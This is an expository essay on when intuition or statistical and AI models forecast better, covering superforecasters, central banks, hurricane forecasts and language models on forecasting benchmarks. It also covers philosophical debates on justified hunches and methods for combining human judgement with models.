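Superforecasters usually start from a base rate, adjust it for the facts of the case, and revise the result often. Suppose the question is whether a prime minister will lose office within six months. A forecaster finds that four of 40 prime ministers in a similar position fell within six months, so she starts at 10%. Then a small party threatens to leave the government. She judges that such a threat is three times as likely when a government is about to fall as when it is not. This triples the odds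 from 1:9 to 1:3, so she raises her forecast to 25%. If the party is still in the government two months later, she lowers her forecast.

Most of this is deliberate reasoning. Superforecasters also did better than other volunteers on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, such as the bat-and-ball problem. But the forecaster had no table to consult, so she had to judge for herself that the threat was three times as likely before a collapse, and which 40 prime ministers were similar enough to count. She may be able to give reasons for both choices, but she chose the exact numbers partly by intuition.

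These fine adjustments seem to contain real information. When the researchers rounded superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest 5%, the forecasts became less accurate, whereas ordinary volunteers' forecasts lost little accuracy even with much coarser rounding. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää and colleagues, 2021) analysed why training, teamwork and selection had improved forecasts in the tournament. It found that a large part of the improvement from each came from reducing random error, which would also have helped Goldberg's psychologists.

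### Pairing forecasters with models

IARPA next ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which tested whether people and models could forecast better together. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the systems, SAGE. Over eight months, 1,085 volunteers answered 398 questions. Some saw a statistical model's forecast before giving their own, while others saw only the historical data. SAGE combined the human and machine forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records and correcting for overconfidence.

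The hybrid system was more accurate than a comparison group of people without machine forecasts. Skilled volunteers who saw the model's forecasts also did better than those who saw only the data. These results show that models can improve a crowd's forecasts. They are weaker evidence that people improve on models, because the statistical models could only forecast questions with a series of past figures, such as exchange rates, and many political questions have none.

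Abeliuk and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, estimated how much weight volunteers in the competition gave to the machine forecasts. The volunteers rarely trusted the models and tended to choose ones that agreed with what they already believed. Only the best forecasters relied on the models when the models were likely to be right.

### Judgement in central banks

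A central bank's economists normally begin with a model's forecast and change it by hand. For example, if the government is about to raise a sales tax and the model doesn't include the increase, they add its likely effect to the forecast for prices. They may also make a rougher adjustment because businesses they have spoken to sound unusually worried. The officials who set interest rates then often add their own views.

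*Forecasting Inflation* (Faust and Wright, 2013) compared a wide range of statistical methods with judgemental forecasts of American inflation, including surveys of professional forecasters. The judgemental forecasts were more accurate, often by a wide margin, but a very simple formula did about as well as they did. It starts from the forecasters' estimate of inflation in the current quarter and moves smoothly towards their long-run forecast. If forecasters estimate inflation at 4% now and expect 2% in the long run, a formula that halves the gap each quarter will predict 3%, then 2.5%, then 2.25%.

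The forecasters' advantage therefore seems to lie mainly in their estimates of the current quarter and the long run. To estimate the current quarter, they can use petrol prices, news of a tax change and dozens of other early signs. Their long-run forecast reflects how far they trust the central bank to meet its target. They add little by using their own judgement to forecast the period in between.

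*Comparing Greenbook and Reduced Form Forecasts Using a Large Realtime Dataset* (2009), an earlier paper by the same economists, complicates this account. It compares statistical forecasts with those made by the staff of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. For economic growth, the staff had almost no advantage over a simple statistical method once the researchers allowed for the staff's better assessment of the current quarter. For inflation, the staff did better than all the statistical methods. These results don't show that intuition gave the staff their advantage, since they discuss their forecasts at length and have their own models.

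Central banks underestimated the inflation that followed the pandemic, even though they used judgement in their forecasts. In November 2021 the Bank of England expected British inflation to peak at about 5%, but it reached 11.1% in October 2022. The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, to review its methods. In April 2024 he reported that other forecasters had made similar errors, largely because nobody had foreseen the rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. He also found that the Bank's software was out of date and its main model had serious shortcomings, which staff made up for with improvised fixes and adjustments.

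Such adjustments can keep a poor model in use for years. If economists correct its forecast by hand every quarter and publish only the result, outsiders cannot tell whether a later error came from the model or the correction. Bernanke recommended rebuilding the models, using alternative scenarios more, and having staff examine whether large errors came from faulty models or faulty judgements, but he did not propose removing human judgement.

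### Weather forecasters

For decades, human forecasters improved on the computer models they worked with. Novak and colleagues (2014), in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, found that forecasters at an American government centre did 20% to 40% better than two American models, and 5% to 15% better than the leading European one, at predicting where at least an inch of rain would fall the next day. Their changes to the temperature guidance helped most when they were at least 8°F, much as planners' large changes to sales forecasts did better than small ones.

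The forecasters did not beat the best formula, which combined many model runs and corrected them for past errors. The forecasters knew, among other things, how each model tended to go wrong. A computer can learn that too if it has enough old forecasts to compare with the actual weather.

Hurricanes are a harder test because they are rarer and more dangerous. The US National Hurricane Center publishes an official forecast every six hours during a storm. *Forecast Verification Report, 2024 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025) reports that the center's predictions of Atlantic storms' paths in 2024 were the most accurate on record at every range. In 2025 forecasters also began using machine-learning models, including one from Google DeepMind that learns from past storms instead of solving the equations of physics.

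The table compares DeepMind's model with the official forecasts. The 2025 results come from *Forecast Verification Report, 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), and the 2026 results come from *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026).

| Season | Path of the storm | Strength of the storm |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 2025 | Model slightly better up to three days ahead | Forecasters better at 12 hours and four days, otherwise about level |
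| Eastern Pacific, 2025 | Model better from two to five days ahead | Forecasters among the best at every range, model weaker beyond two days |
| Atlantic and Pacific, 2026, to 6 September | Model better, by as much as 30% at five days | About level |

Although the forecasters could consult the model before they issued their own forecasts, they predicted storms' paths less accurately than the model alone. Clinicians who had a model's answer also did worse than the model alone in four of the seven studies that Campagner and colleagues examined. The forecasters' Atlantic path forecasts in 2025 were still more accurate than their average over the previous five years, and they beat nearly every other model.

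Forecasters also deliberately accept some loss of accuracy. A model's predicted path may swing from one run to the next, and an official deciding whether to evacuate a city can't keep changing the order. Forecasters therefore move the official path gradually until they are sure that a shift is real. Lowry describes how DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell in 2026 jumped far more than the official ones, even though their errors were much smaller. A score based only on distance doesn't measure the benefit of a steady forecast.

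The evidence that forecasters add accuracy is stronger for storms that suddenly strengthen. Meteorologists call an increase in a storm's winds of at least 30 knots in 24 hours *rapid intensification*. Cangialosi and colleagues found that from 2023 to 2025, official forecasts caught more of these cases than the models did, and scored better overall when false alarms were penalised. However, two of those three seasons came before the centre used DeepMind's model, so most of this advantage was over older models.

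Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida in October 2026, followed the general pattern. According to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), conventional models at first predicted that the storm would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the right part of Florida from the start. The official forecast, which blends several models, was better on the storm's strength.

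Forecasters also need knowledge to see which model not to trust. The European weather centre's AI model predicted the paths of storms very well in 2025, but Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that it had no skill in predicting their strength. An experienced forecaster would soon learn to use it for path but not for strength. Once people had found the fault, though, the developers could correct it with a formula. Lowry reports that their correction, introduced in August 2026 for one version of the model, cut the error to about a third of its previous size in tests on 2025 storms.

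Quick feedback seems to have given these forecasters good judgement about their own uncertainty. They use judgement to set the probability that a patch of disturbed weather will become a tropical storm. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the forecasters' two-day probabilities for the Atlantic in 2025 generally matched how often storms formed. The seven-day probabilities were less accurate, and storms the forecasters thought unlikely formed more often than predicted.

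### Language models and expert forecasters

Language models can now attempt the political and economic questions that once had no good model. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters on two kinds of question. *Dataset questions* ask how a published figure, such as a share price, will change. *Market questions* come from forecasting and betting sites and often concern one-off events. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported an earlier lead for superforecasters, who had a Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). The researchers projected that models would catch up in late 2026.

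In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on market questions. In April, superforecasters had still led on those questions by 80.3 points to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. Superforecasters work in a similar way, so the system's success suggests that much of their skill lay in steps that someone could write down.

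Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the matter, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024. The objection is fair, because the institute has to estimate how the same people would have done on later questions, and it accepts that this estimate becomes less reliable with time.

Another difficulty is that entrants see the current market price before they answer a market question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that by 11 August 2026, none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten that price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, but neither had clearly shown any information beyond the price on these questions. The price reflects bets and forecasts made largely by people, so a system that starts from it is already using human judgement.

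Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids both problems. It gives the same new questions to a team of ten professional forecasters, known as Pros, and to AI bots that can't see the Pros' answers. The score for a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(bots' probability of what happened / Pros' probability of what happened)

The table shows the bot team's average score in each season, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of −20 means that if the bots gave the actual outcome a 50% chance, the Pros gave it about 61%.

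| Season | Bots' score against Pros |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest result, a score of −0.26 published on 1 December 2026, is as close to a tie as such a test is likely to get. If the bots gave an outcome 50%, that score would put the Pros at 50.1%. The best individual Pros still have a slight edge, since four of the ten finished above every bot, but a season earlier Pros had taken nine of the top ten places. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot led the open Metaculus Cup on 20 August, ahead of two people. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with a company that makes such bots, had written that language models could not compete with the best people.

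The Pros could still have something to add despite the tie, but Metaculus scored the teams separately, so its results don't show how much a combined team would gain.

Some recent evidence shows people forecasting better than a market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 races from the day before the American midterm elections. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086, against 0.101 for the betting site Polymarket, assuming that the Democrat won an undecided race in Alaska. But the company was evaluating its own work, and the 16 races were not independent. Superforecasters were more confident about the Democrats in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, all of whom won, so a single correct view of the national mood could explain much of their lead. The comparison did not include AI forecasters.

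People may keep a clearer advantage on *conditional* questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters, though they had no new measurements yet. The gap matters because most decisions depend on conditional forecasts, such as what will happen if a founder enters a market.

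Both people and machines have struggled to forecast progress in AI. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, which it then did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress more than AI experts had, though the experts were also too cautious. Starting from a base rate works badly when the rate is changing this fast, and people who worked in the field may have seen signs of the change that good general forecasters missed.

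## Whether a feeling one cannot explain can justify a decision

A forecaster with a long record of scored predictions can defend a hunch by pointing to the record. Most people who act on a gut feeling have no such record and can't give a reason for the feeling. Philosophers disagree about whether a belief formed this way can be *justified*, meaning that the person is entitled to hold it and is not merely lucky if it is true.

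### Three thought experiments

A chicken-sexer looks at a day-old chick and correctly says that it is male, but has no idea how she can tell. This is a real job, which exists because egg producers want to pick out the females early. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, report that experts sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each for less than half a second. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, passes on one expert's remark: "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

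The philosopher Laurence BonJour invented a character named Norman. In Beddor's (2026) retelling in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, Norman is clairvoyant and his hunches are always right, but he has never checked them and has no evidence for or against having such a power. One day he has a hunch that the American president is in New York, and he believes it.

Nagel (2012) quotes Keith Lehrer's Truetemp case in *Knowledge and Reliability*. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Truetemp's head. The device measures the temperature and makes him think of it. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so often, but he accepts the thoughts and never checks a thermometer. He correctly thinks it is 104 degrees.

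BonJour denies that Norman's unexplained belief is knowledge, and Lehrer says the same of Truetemp's. A real chicken-sexer seems to be in a better position. She may be unable to explain a particular judgement, but her training and results give her good reason to trust it. According to Horsey, a Japanese school trained sexers for two years, and instructors point out the telling features to their students. Anyone can also check the sorting five or six weeks later, when adult feathers appear.

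### Reliabilism and internalism

*Reliabilists* hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, even if the person doesn't know that the process is reliable. Alvin Goldman, who did most to develop the theory, gave perception and memory as examples of good processes, and wishful thinking and "mere hunchwork" as bad ones. Reliabilism therefore doesn't favour gut feelings in general. One nurse's unease may come from well-trained recognition and another's from fatigue after a long shift, and only the first would produce a justified belief, even if the two feel the same.

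*Internalists* reply that the person must be able to tell a reliable hunch from a worthless one. The simplest form of reliabilism implies that Norman's belief is justified even though he cannot do this. BonJour later wrote of a similar clairvoyant, Amanda, that as far as she can tell her beliefs are "no different from that of a stray hunch or arbitrary conviction". In practice, if a reliable hunch needs no support, people with unreliable hunches will feel just as entitled to act on theirs.

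Goldman answered that Norman has evidence against his hunch. If he were clairvoyant, he would by now have noticed himself believing odd things that later proved true. He has noticed nothing of the kind, so he should doubt the hunch. Beddor tests this answer with Baby Norman, who believes by clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen. The baby has had no time to learn that such powers are doubtful, and Beddor is inclined to call his belief justified. Goldman's answer is convincing, but it concedes much of what internalists wanted, because it makes justification depend partly on what people have reason to think about their own reliability.

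Nagel defends reliabilism differently. She points out that Truetemp's belief forms in two stages. The device reliably puts a temperature into his mind, and he then accepts this puzzling thought without question. A person who accepts whatever odd thoughts occur to them will often be wrong, so the process as a whole is not reliable. Similarly, a nurse on a hospital ward may have informative feelings and still be wrong to trust them all.

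Internalists have a stronger example in the hypothetical case of Renée. An evil demon deceives her senses throughout her life. She seems to see a coffee cup and believes it is there. Perception is unreliable in her world, so simple reliabilism implies that her belief is unjustified, although she has no reason to doubt it. Some philosophers say she is blameless but not justified, like a driver who does 61 in a 60 zone because the speedometer has just broken and shows 59. Beddor finds this unsatisfying because it is hard to say what else Renée ought to believe.

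Internalism has the opposite weakness. Beddor notes that a belief can meet the usual internalist standard even if the person formed it by a method that mostly produces false beliefs. Doctors who bled their patients could give reasons for the treatment, but those reasons did not make it effective.

The two sides seem to be answering different questions. Someone judging whether a nurse behaved responsibly will ask what she could have known at the time, as internalists do, while someone deciding whether a hospital should act on nurses' feelings will ask how often those feelings are right.

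### A feeling as an instrument reading

A middle position is to treat a gut feeling like an instrument reading. In 1973, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. We can trust a thermometer without knowing how it works, as long as somebody has checked it. If Truetemp compared his thoughts about the temperature with a real thermometer on fifty days and they always matched, he could reasonably rely on them from then on, even if he never learned about the device that causes them.

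This gives each side most of what it wants. The feeling has to be reliable, and the nurse can state a reason, though it is about her feelings in general and not the child in front of her. Other people can also use the feeling. A doctor who knows the nurse's record can take her worry into account without sharing it.

It also separates belief from action, which the thought experiments do not. In the earlier example of 1,000 children on a ward, nurses worried about 61, and 12 of those deteriorated. A nurse who concluded from her worry that a child was deteriorating would be wrong four times in five, so by the reliabilist standard her belief would be unjustified. But a 20% chance of deterioration is a good reason to call a doctor, so she can be justified in acting on her worry even if that belief is not justified.

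The position is harder to apply when people disagree about which past cases count. Suppose that 9 of those 12 children were among 20 babies who worried the nurses, and the other 3 were among 41 older children who did. A two-year-old who worries a nurse then has a 20% risk by the overall record but only 7% by the record for older children. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*. In Earl Conee and Richard Feldman's version, a woman sees a maple tree from her window, and the process behind her belief could be described as vision, vision in good light or vision on a Tuesday afternoon, each of which may have a different error rate. A narrower class resembles the present case more closely but contains fewer past cases. The problem is not specific to gut feelings, because statisticians also face it when they choose a base rate.

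Intuition, like an instrument, can fail in unusual conditions. Experienced bird-watchers often recognise a bird by its overall look, which they call its "jizz", without being able to pick out separate features. They find such identifications reliable but still want them confirmed. Horsey describes a crowd that gathered to see a distant wading bird whose jizz nobody recognised. When it came closer, they saw that it was a very common species that had lost its tail.

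A founder's feeling about a new market may be accurate, but nobody has checked how reliable it is, so neither she nor anyone else knows how much weight to give it.

### Bishop and Trout's case for proven rules

The philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout apply the same standard to whole methods of reasoning. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (2005), they complain that philosophers test theories of justification against their own reactions to imaginary cases, when they should be helping people to reason better. They rely heavily on the research that followed Meehl. Their case for prediction rules runs roughly as follows:

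1. Given the same evidence, well-tested prediction rules are at least as accurate as experts, and usually more accurate.
2. If two methods take about the same effort, people should use the more reliable one.
3. People should therefore follow a well-tested rule, even when their own judgement seems to them better supported.

An admissions officer may have a thoughtful reason for every decision and still predict students' grades less accurately than a formula that adds two numbers. This is a difficulty for internalists, who hold that justification depends on reasons a person can access, and equally for anyone who trusts a feeling because it is strong.

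The first premise does not cover a feeling that responds to something the rule leaves out, and it is less certain in medical diagnosis. But where a rule has proved itself on the same kind of case, by this argument the person who wants to depart from it must justify doing so. Her feeling needs a track record too, and she could build one by following Meehl's proposal to write down her confidence each time she disagrees with the rule.

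### Calculations that the gut rejects

Sometimes the calculation is what lacks a track record. A donor may calculate that a small charity with an unusual plan does a hundred times as much good per dollar as a well-known one, yet feel sure that this can't be right. Such calculations usually compare *expected values*, which weight each possible result by its probability.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defended the donor's reaction in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). His first example is a beer review site that treated every beer as if it already had ten average reviews, with a score of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three perfect reviews therefore scored 3.97, because three reviews are too few to move it far from the average, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scored 4.70.

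Karnofsky treats estimates of how much good an action does in the same way. The *prior* is what we would expect of an action before seeing the estimate. Suppose that the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that both the prior and the estimate's error follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The best guess after seeing the estimate is then

adjusted value = estimate / (error² + 1)

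where *error* is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. The table shows what becomes of an estimate of 10.

| Error of the estimate | Adjusted value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

In the last row, the estimate is so imprecise that the true value could easily be 0 or 20, so it should hardly change what we expect. If wilder claims also have larger errors, they deserve less weight. An estimate of 100 with an error of 100 shrinks to 0.01. Karnofsky uses this to answer *Pascal's mugging*, a puzzle in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people by magic. A naive calculation favours paying if the number is large enough, however unlikely the threat. After the adjustment, a larger number makes paying less attractive.

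Gut feeling can inform a decision through the prior, which Karnofsky thinks people can rarely write down because it draws on many kinds of past experience. He thinks a formal version limited to what he could name and justify might be much less accurate than his gut. On this view, a donor's sense that a result is absurd may be real information missing from the calculation.

The adjustment depends heavily on the prior, as two readers showed in comments on the post. David Barry took a charity estimated to save a life for $100 and assumed that this put it among the best 5%. A typical charity would then save a life for about $260 if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of ten, and for about $4,500 if they differ by a factor of 10,000. Few people have a gut feeling precise enough to choose between those ranges.

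The philosopher Toby Ord agreed that people should adjust their estimates but objected that a normal curve is the wrong prior for extreme cases. Suppose that, in the example, one action in 100 belongs to a group whose values are spread 100 times as widely as the rest. An estimate of 100 with an error of 10 then shrinks only to about 99, whereas the original prior would reduce it to about 1 because it makes a true value of 100 practically impossible. Karnofsky could reply that mistakes can be extreme too, since one misplaced decimal point can multiply a result by ten. The formula alone can't determine whether a startling estimate is correct.

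### One chain of reasoning or many perspectives

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Karnofsky restated his view without relying on a formula. Someone using *sequence thinking* reasons from a single model of the world, making a best guess at each step and accepting whatever follows. Someone using *cluster thinking* considers what several perspectives recommend and weighs them by how likely each is to survive further investigation.

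He compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker might halve the estimate for the first charity twice, and cut the estimate for the second by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn. This divides the first estimate by 4 and the second by 8,000, but if the space charity started out a million times better, it would still come out 500 times better. A cluster thinker would treat that result as only one argument for the space charity, and a weak one because the inputs are so uncertain. They would choose the vaccination charity because its estimate is more reliable, experts approve of it, and charities of its kind have a better record.

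Cluster thinking limits the damage a single bad guess can do. Karnofsky mentions Robin Hanson's argument for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. The argument depends on ten propositions, each of which Hanson considers 50% to 80% likely. At 70% each, the chance that all ten hold is about 3%. If one of them really has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being true, the combined chance falls to about 1 in 2.5 million.

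Sequence thinkers and cluster thinkers both calculate and both have to guess, so, as Karnofsky points out, the contrast between them is not one between calculation and intuition. For example, the sequence thinker guesses what colonising space would be worth, and the cluster thinker guesses how far to trust that figure. Karnofsky recommends cluster thinking for the final choice between options and sequence thinking for finding and examining new ideas.

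### Objections to trusting the gut

*Feelings are insensitive to scale.* Helping 100,000 people may feel much the same as helping 1,000. Another commenter on the 2011 post, Jonah S., argued that charities may differ by many orders of magnitude, so a method that is barely sensitive to such differences will miss what matters most. Karnofsky accepts that sequence thinking is a good remedy for this. The objection applies directly to cluster thinking, because limiting the weight of any one argument protects people from false large numbers but also leads them to ignore some true ones.

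One objection to trusting a feeling one cannot explain is that feelings favour the familiar. Karnofsky wants stranger conclusions to have firmer support, but he thinks most people take this much too far. His own history is evidence for the objection. He at first resisted the idea that aid does more good in poor countries than in rich ones, because it seemed to rest on a naive chain of logic, but later came to see it as extremely important.

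*People can use a feeling as an excuse to ignore an unwelcome result.* Karnofsky admits that trusting one's gut "can be an excuse for going with what one wants to believe". Outsiders can't check a feeling for fairness as they can a formula.

Informal judgement is also subject to the statistical problems that affect calculation. When people choose the highest of many uncertain estimates, they tend to pick one that is too high, which is called the *optimizer's curse*. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) observes that a donor who compares charities by how she feels about them also faces uncertainty, possible bias and something like a search for the best option. She may therefore feel best about the charity she most overrates.

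Karnofsky's main reply is that a very uncertain calculation relies on intuition just as much as an unexplained feeling does. Somebody has to guess the most important inputs, and can often reach any conclusion by changing them. The choice is then between trusting intuitions about the parts and an intuition about the whole. Research on experts favours intuitions about the parts, since people are usually better at noticing relevant facts than at combining them. But that research comes from repeated decisions with observable inputs, and nobody can observe the value of colonising space. Karnofsky also prefers to admit openly that a judgment is intuitive so that other people can challenge it. This makes it harder to use intuition as an excuse, though people who share the same blind spot are unlikely to notice it.

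### Signs that a feeling deserves weight

The best evidence on whether an unexplained feeling can justify a decision is a record of which was right when such feelings disagreed with similar calculations in the past. The strength of the feeling is a poor substitute for that record. No such record exists for many large decisions, but a person can still test what the feeling responds to.

A donor who feels an unexplained unease about a plan favoured by a calculation could imagine the plan helping ten times as many people, or a tenth as many. If her unease stays the same, it is not evidence about the size of the benefit, though it may still reflect a sound doubt about the people running the charity. She could also imagine that the calculation had favoured a cause she already supports. If she would then have accepted equally rough figures, she is objecting to the conclusion rather than the reasoning.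 If the unease fades after a few weeks of reading, even though she has learned nothing that answers it, she was probably reacting to the plan's unfamiliarity.

Looking for what the calculation might have missed also helps. She may find that it assumes the charity can hire fifty nurses in a district that has ten. She can then correct the figure, and she no longer needs the feeling as a separate reason. If a careful search finds nothing, the feeling might still be right, as the chicken-sexer's is, but without a track record she has little reason to think so. The feeling could justify a small step that she can reverse, such as making a modest first donation or asking for a second opinion, much more easily than a refusal to help at all.

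## Ways of combining intuition with a model

A decision-maker can average her intuitive estimate with the model's, use her intuition as an input to the model, or rely on the model for some cases and her own judgment for the rest. She can also look at the model's answer and then make up her own mind, which is the easiest method to arrange but has a poor record.

### Averaging

One method is to take the midpoint between a manager's forecast and a model's, with the manager writing hers down before she sees the model's. Blattberg and Hoch's *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990) tested combinations of managers and simple statistical models in five business forecasting situations, such as predicting how many customers would redeem a coupon. The combination always beat either alone, even when the two were weighted equally. On average, it explained 16% more of the variation in results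 than the better of the two.

Suppose a model predicts sales of 900 jackets, a manager predicts 1,100, and the shop sells 1,020. The model's prediction is 120 too low and the manager's is 80 too high, so their average of 1,000 is off by only 20. Errors cancel like this about half the time if they are independent, and less often if the manager and the model tend to make the same mistakes. The table shows the typical error of a plain average when the model's typical error is 10.

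| Correlation between the errors | Manager as accurate as the model | Manager's errors twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 11.2 |
| 0.5 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| 0.9 | 9.7 | 14.7 |

Equal weights are a mistake in the last column, even if the errors are independent. With independent errors, the model should get 80% of the weight, which would reduce the error to 8.9. But choosing such weights requires knowing how accurate the model and the intuitive judgments are, and a company without a record of their accuracy may do best with equal weights.

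Recent evidence suggests that people and AI systems often share errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared people's and language models' forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. Their errors had a correlation of 0.22. Adding model forecasts to human forecasts already corrected for systematic error reduced the squared error by only about 3%.

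They then told the model to reason as a contrarian. Its own forecasts got worse, but the correlation fell to −0.34 and the reduction in error rose to about 6%. This was the only one of 12 combinations of instructions and data that made the correlation negative, so companies can't count on getting different mistakes from a model just by asking for them. On questions from ForecastBench, the correlation was 0.96, but the human forecasts in that comparison were about twice as bad as always answering 50%, so we can probably learn little from it about good forecasters.

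Averaging works badly when only one of the two forecasts takes account of a decisive fact. If the formula gives Meehl's professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema and a friend who has seen his broken leg gives him 0%, the average is 45%, which is far too high.

### Separate ratings first, overall impression last

An expert's judgement can also be an input to a formula, as nurses' worry is indirectly in the CONCERN system. The best-known example comes from the Israeli army and is described in Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In 1955 the army asked Kahneman, then a lieutenant with a psychology degree, to redesign its interview for recruits. Interviewers had been talking to each recruit for 15 to 20 minutes and forming a general impression of how well he would do. The army had found these impressions almost useless.

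Kahneman had read Meehl's book. He chose six traits, including responsibility and sociability, and wrote factual questions about each, such as how many jobs the recruit had held and how often he saw his friends. Interviewers had to score each trait from 1 to 5 before going on to the next, and a formula would combine the scores. The interviewers were furious, and one complained, "You are turning us into robots!" Kahneman compromised by asking them to close their eyes after scoring all six traits, imagine the recruit as a soldier and give him an overall score.

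Some months later, commanding officers' evaluations showed that the sum of the six ratings predicted performance much better than the old interviews had. To Kahneman's surprise, the final intuitive score did just as well as the sum. He gave the two equal weight in the formula.

The same interviewers' intuitive judgments had been nearly worthless when they formed them freely, so the order of the steps seems to have mattered. But the final score may not have added anything to the six ratings, since an interviewer who had just written down six numbers might have averaged them in his head. Kahneman doesn't report how much better the ratings and the final score did together than either did alone.

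With Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, Kahneman later adapted the interview for business decisions in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). They call the method the *mediating assessments protocol*. A board that is considering buying another company would use it roughly as follows:

1. *Choose the assessments.* Before studying the deal, the directors list a handful of questions on which it depends, such as how good the other company's managers are.
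2. *Assess each one separately.* Staff gather facts on each question, if possible without knowing one another's conclusions, and compare the company with similar ones.
3. *Score, discuss and score again.* The directors take one question at a time and write down their own scores before hearing anyone else's.
4. *Decide last.* With all the scores in front of them, the directors discuss the deal as a whole and may use their intuition.

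Most of the evidence for this protocol comes from job interviews. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a correlation with job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. Companies make too few large acquisitions for a similar test. The usual objection that people combine facts badly also applies to the last step, so a board might add up the scores too and ask for a reason if its decision differs from the total.

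Separate ratings fail if they are not made independently. A director who is already set on the deal may give high scores on every question. The list of questions can also omit whatever makes the deal unusual.

### The premortem

In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), Gary Klein, who studied the firefighters, proposed a way to bring out such omissions. Just before a team commits to a plan, the leader asks everyone to imagine that a year has passed and the plan has failed badly. Each person spends a few minutes writing down why. They read out their reasons in turn, and the team looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

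This gives people who feel vaguely uneasy permission to say so and a reason to look for the cause. For example, a founder's colleague who has felt for weeks that something is wrong may realise that the whole plan depends on one supplier.

The evidence for premortems is thinner than their popularity suggests. Klein cites a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington as evidence that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. But the experiment measured how many reasons people gave and of what kind, not whether they were correct. In a later experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010), 178 students evaluated a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing its strengths and weaknesses did. That is useful if people were overconfident,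 as they often are, but a premortem could also lead a team to abandon a good plan, because it lists ways to fail without estimating how likely they are.

### Dividing the cases

A model can decide routine cases and pass the rest to a person. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no rule that lets the more confident party decide each case is safe.

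| Patients | Doctor's estimate of illness | Model's estimate | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 80% | 40 |
| 10 | 80% | 30% | 0 |
| 10 | 30% | 80% | 0 |
| 40 | 30% | 30% | 15 |

The doctor and the model are both perfectly calibrated. Of the 50 patients to whom the doctor gives an 80% chance of illness, 40 are ill, and of the 50 to whom she gives 30%, 15 are ill. The same is true of the model. If a patient is called ill when the estimate is above 50%, the doctor and the model are each right about 75 of the 100 patients. But using the more confident estimate for each patient gives the wrong answer for all 20 patients on whom they disagree, and the right answer for only 65 of the 100. Averaging the two estimates gives 55% for those 20 patients and leads to the same mistakes.

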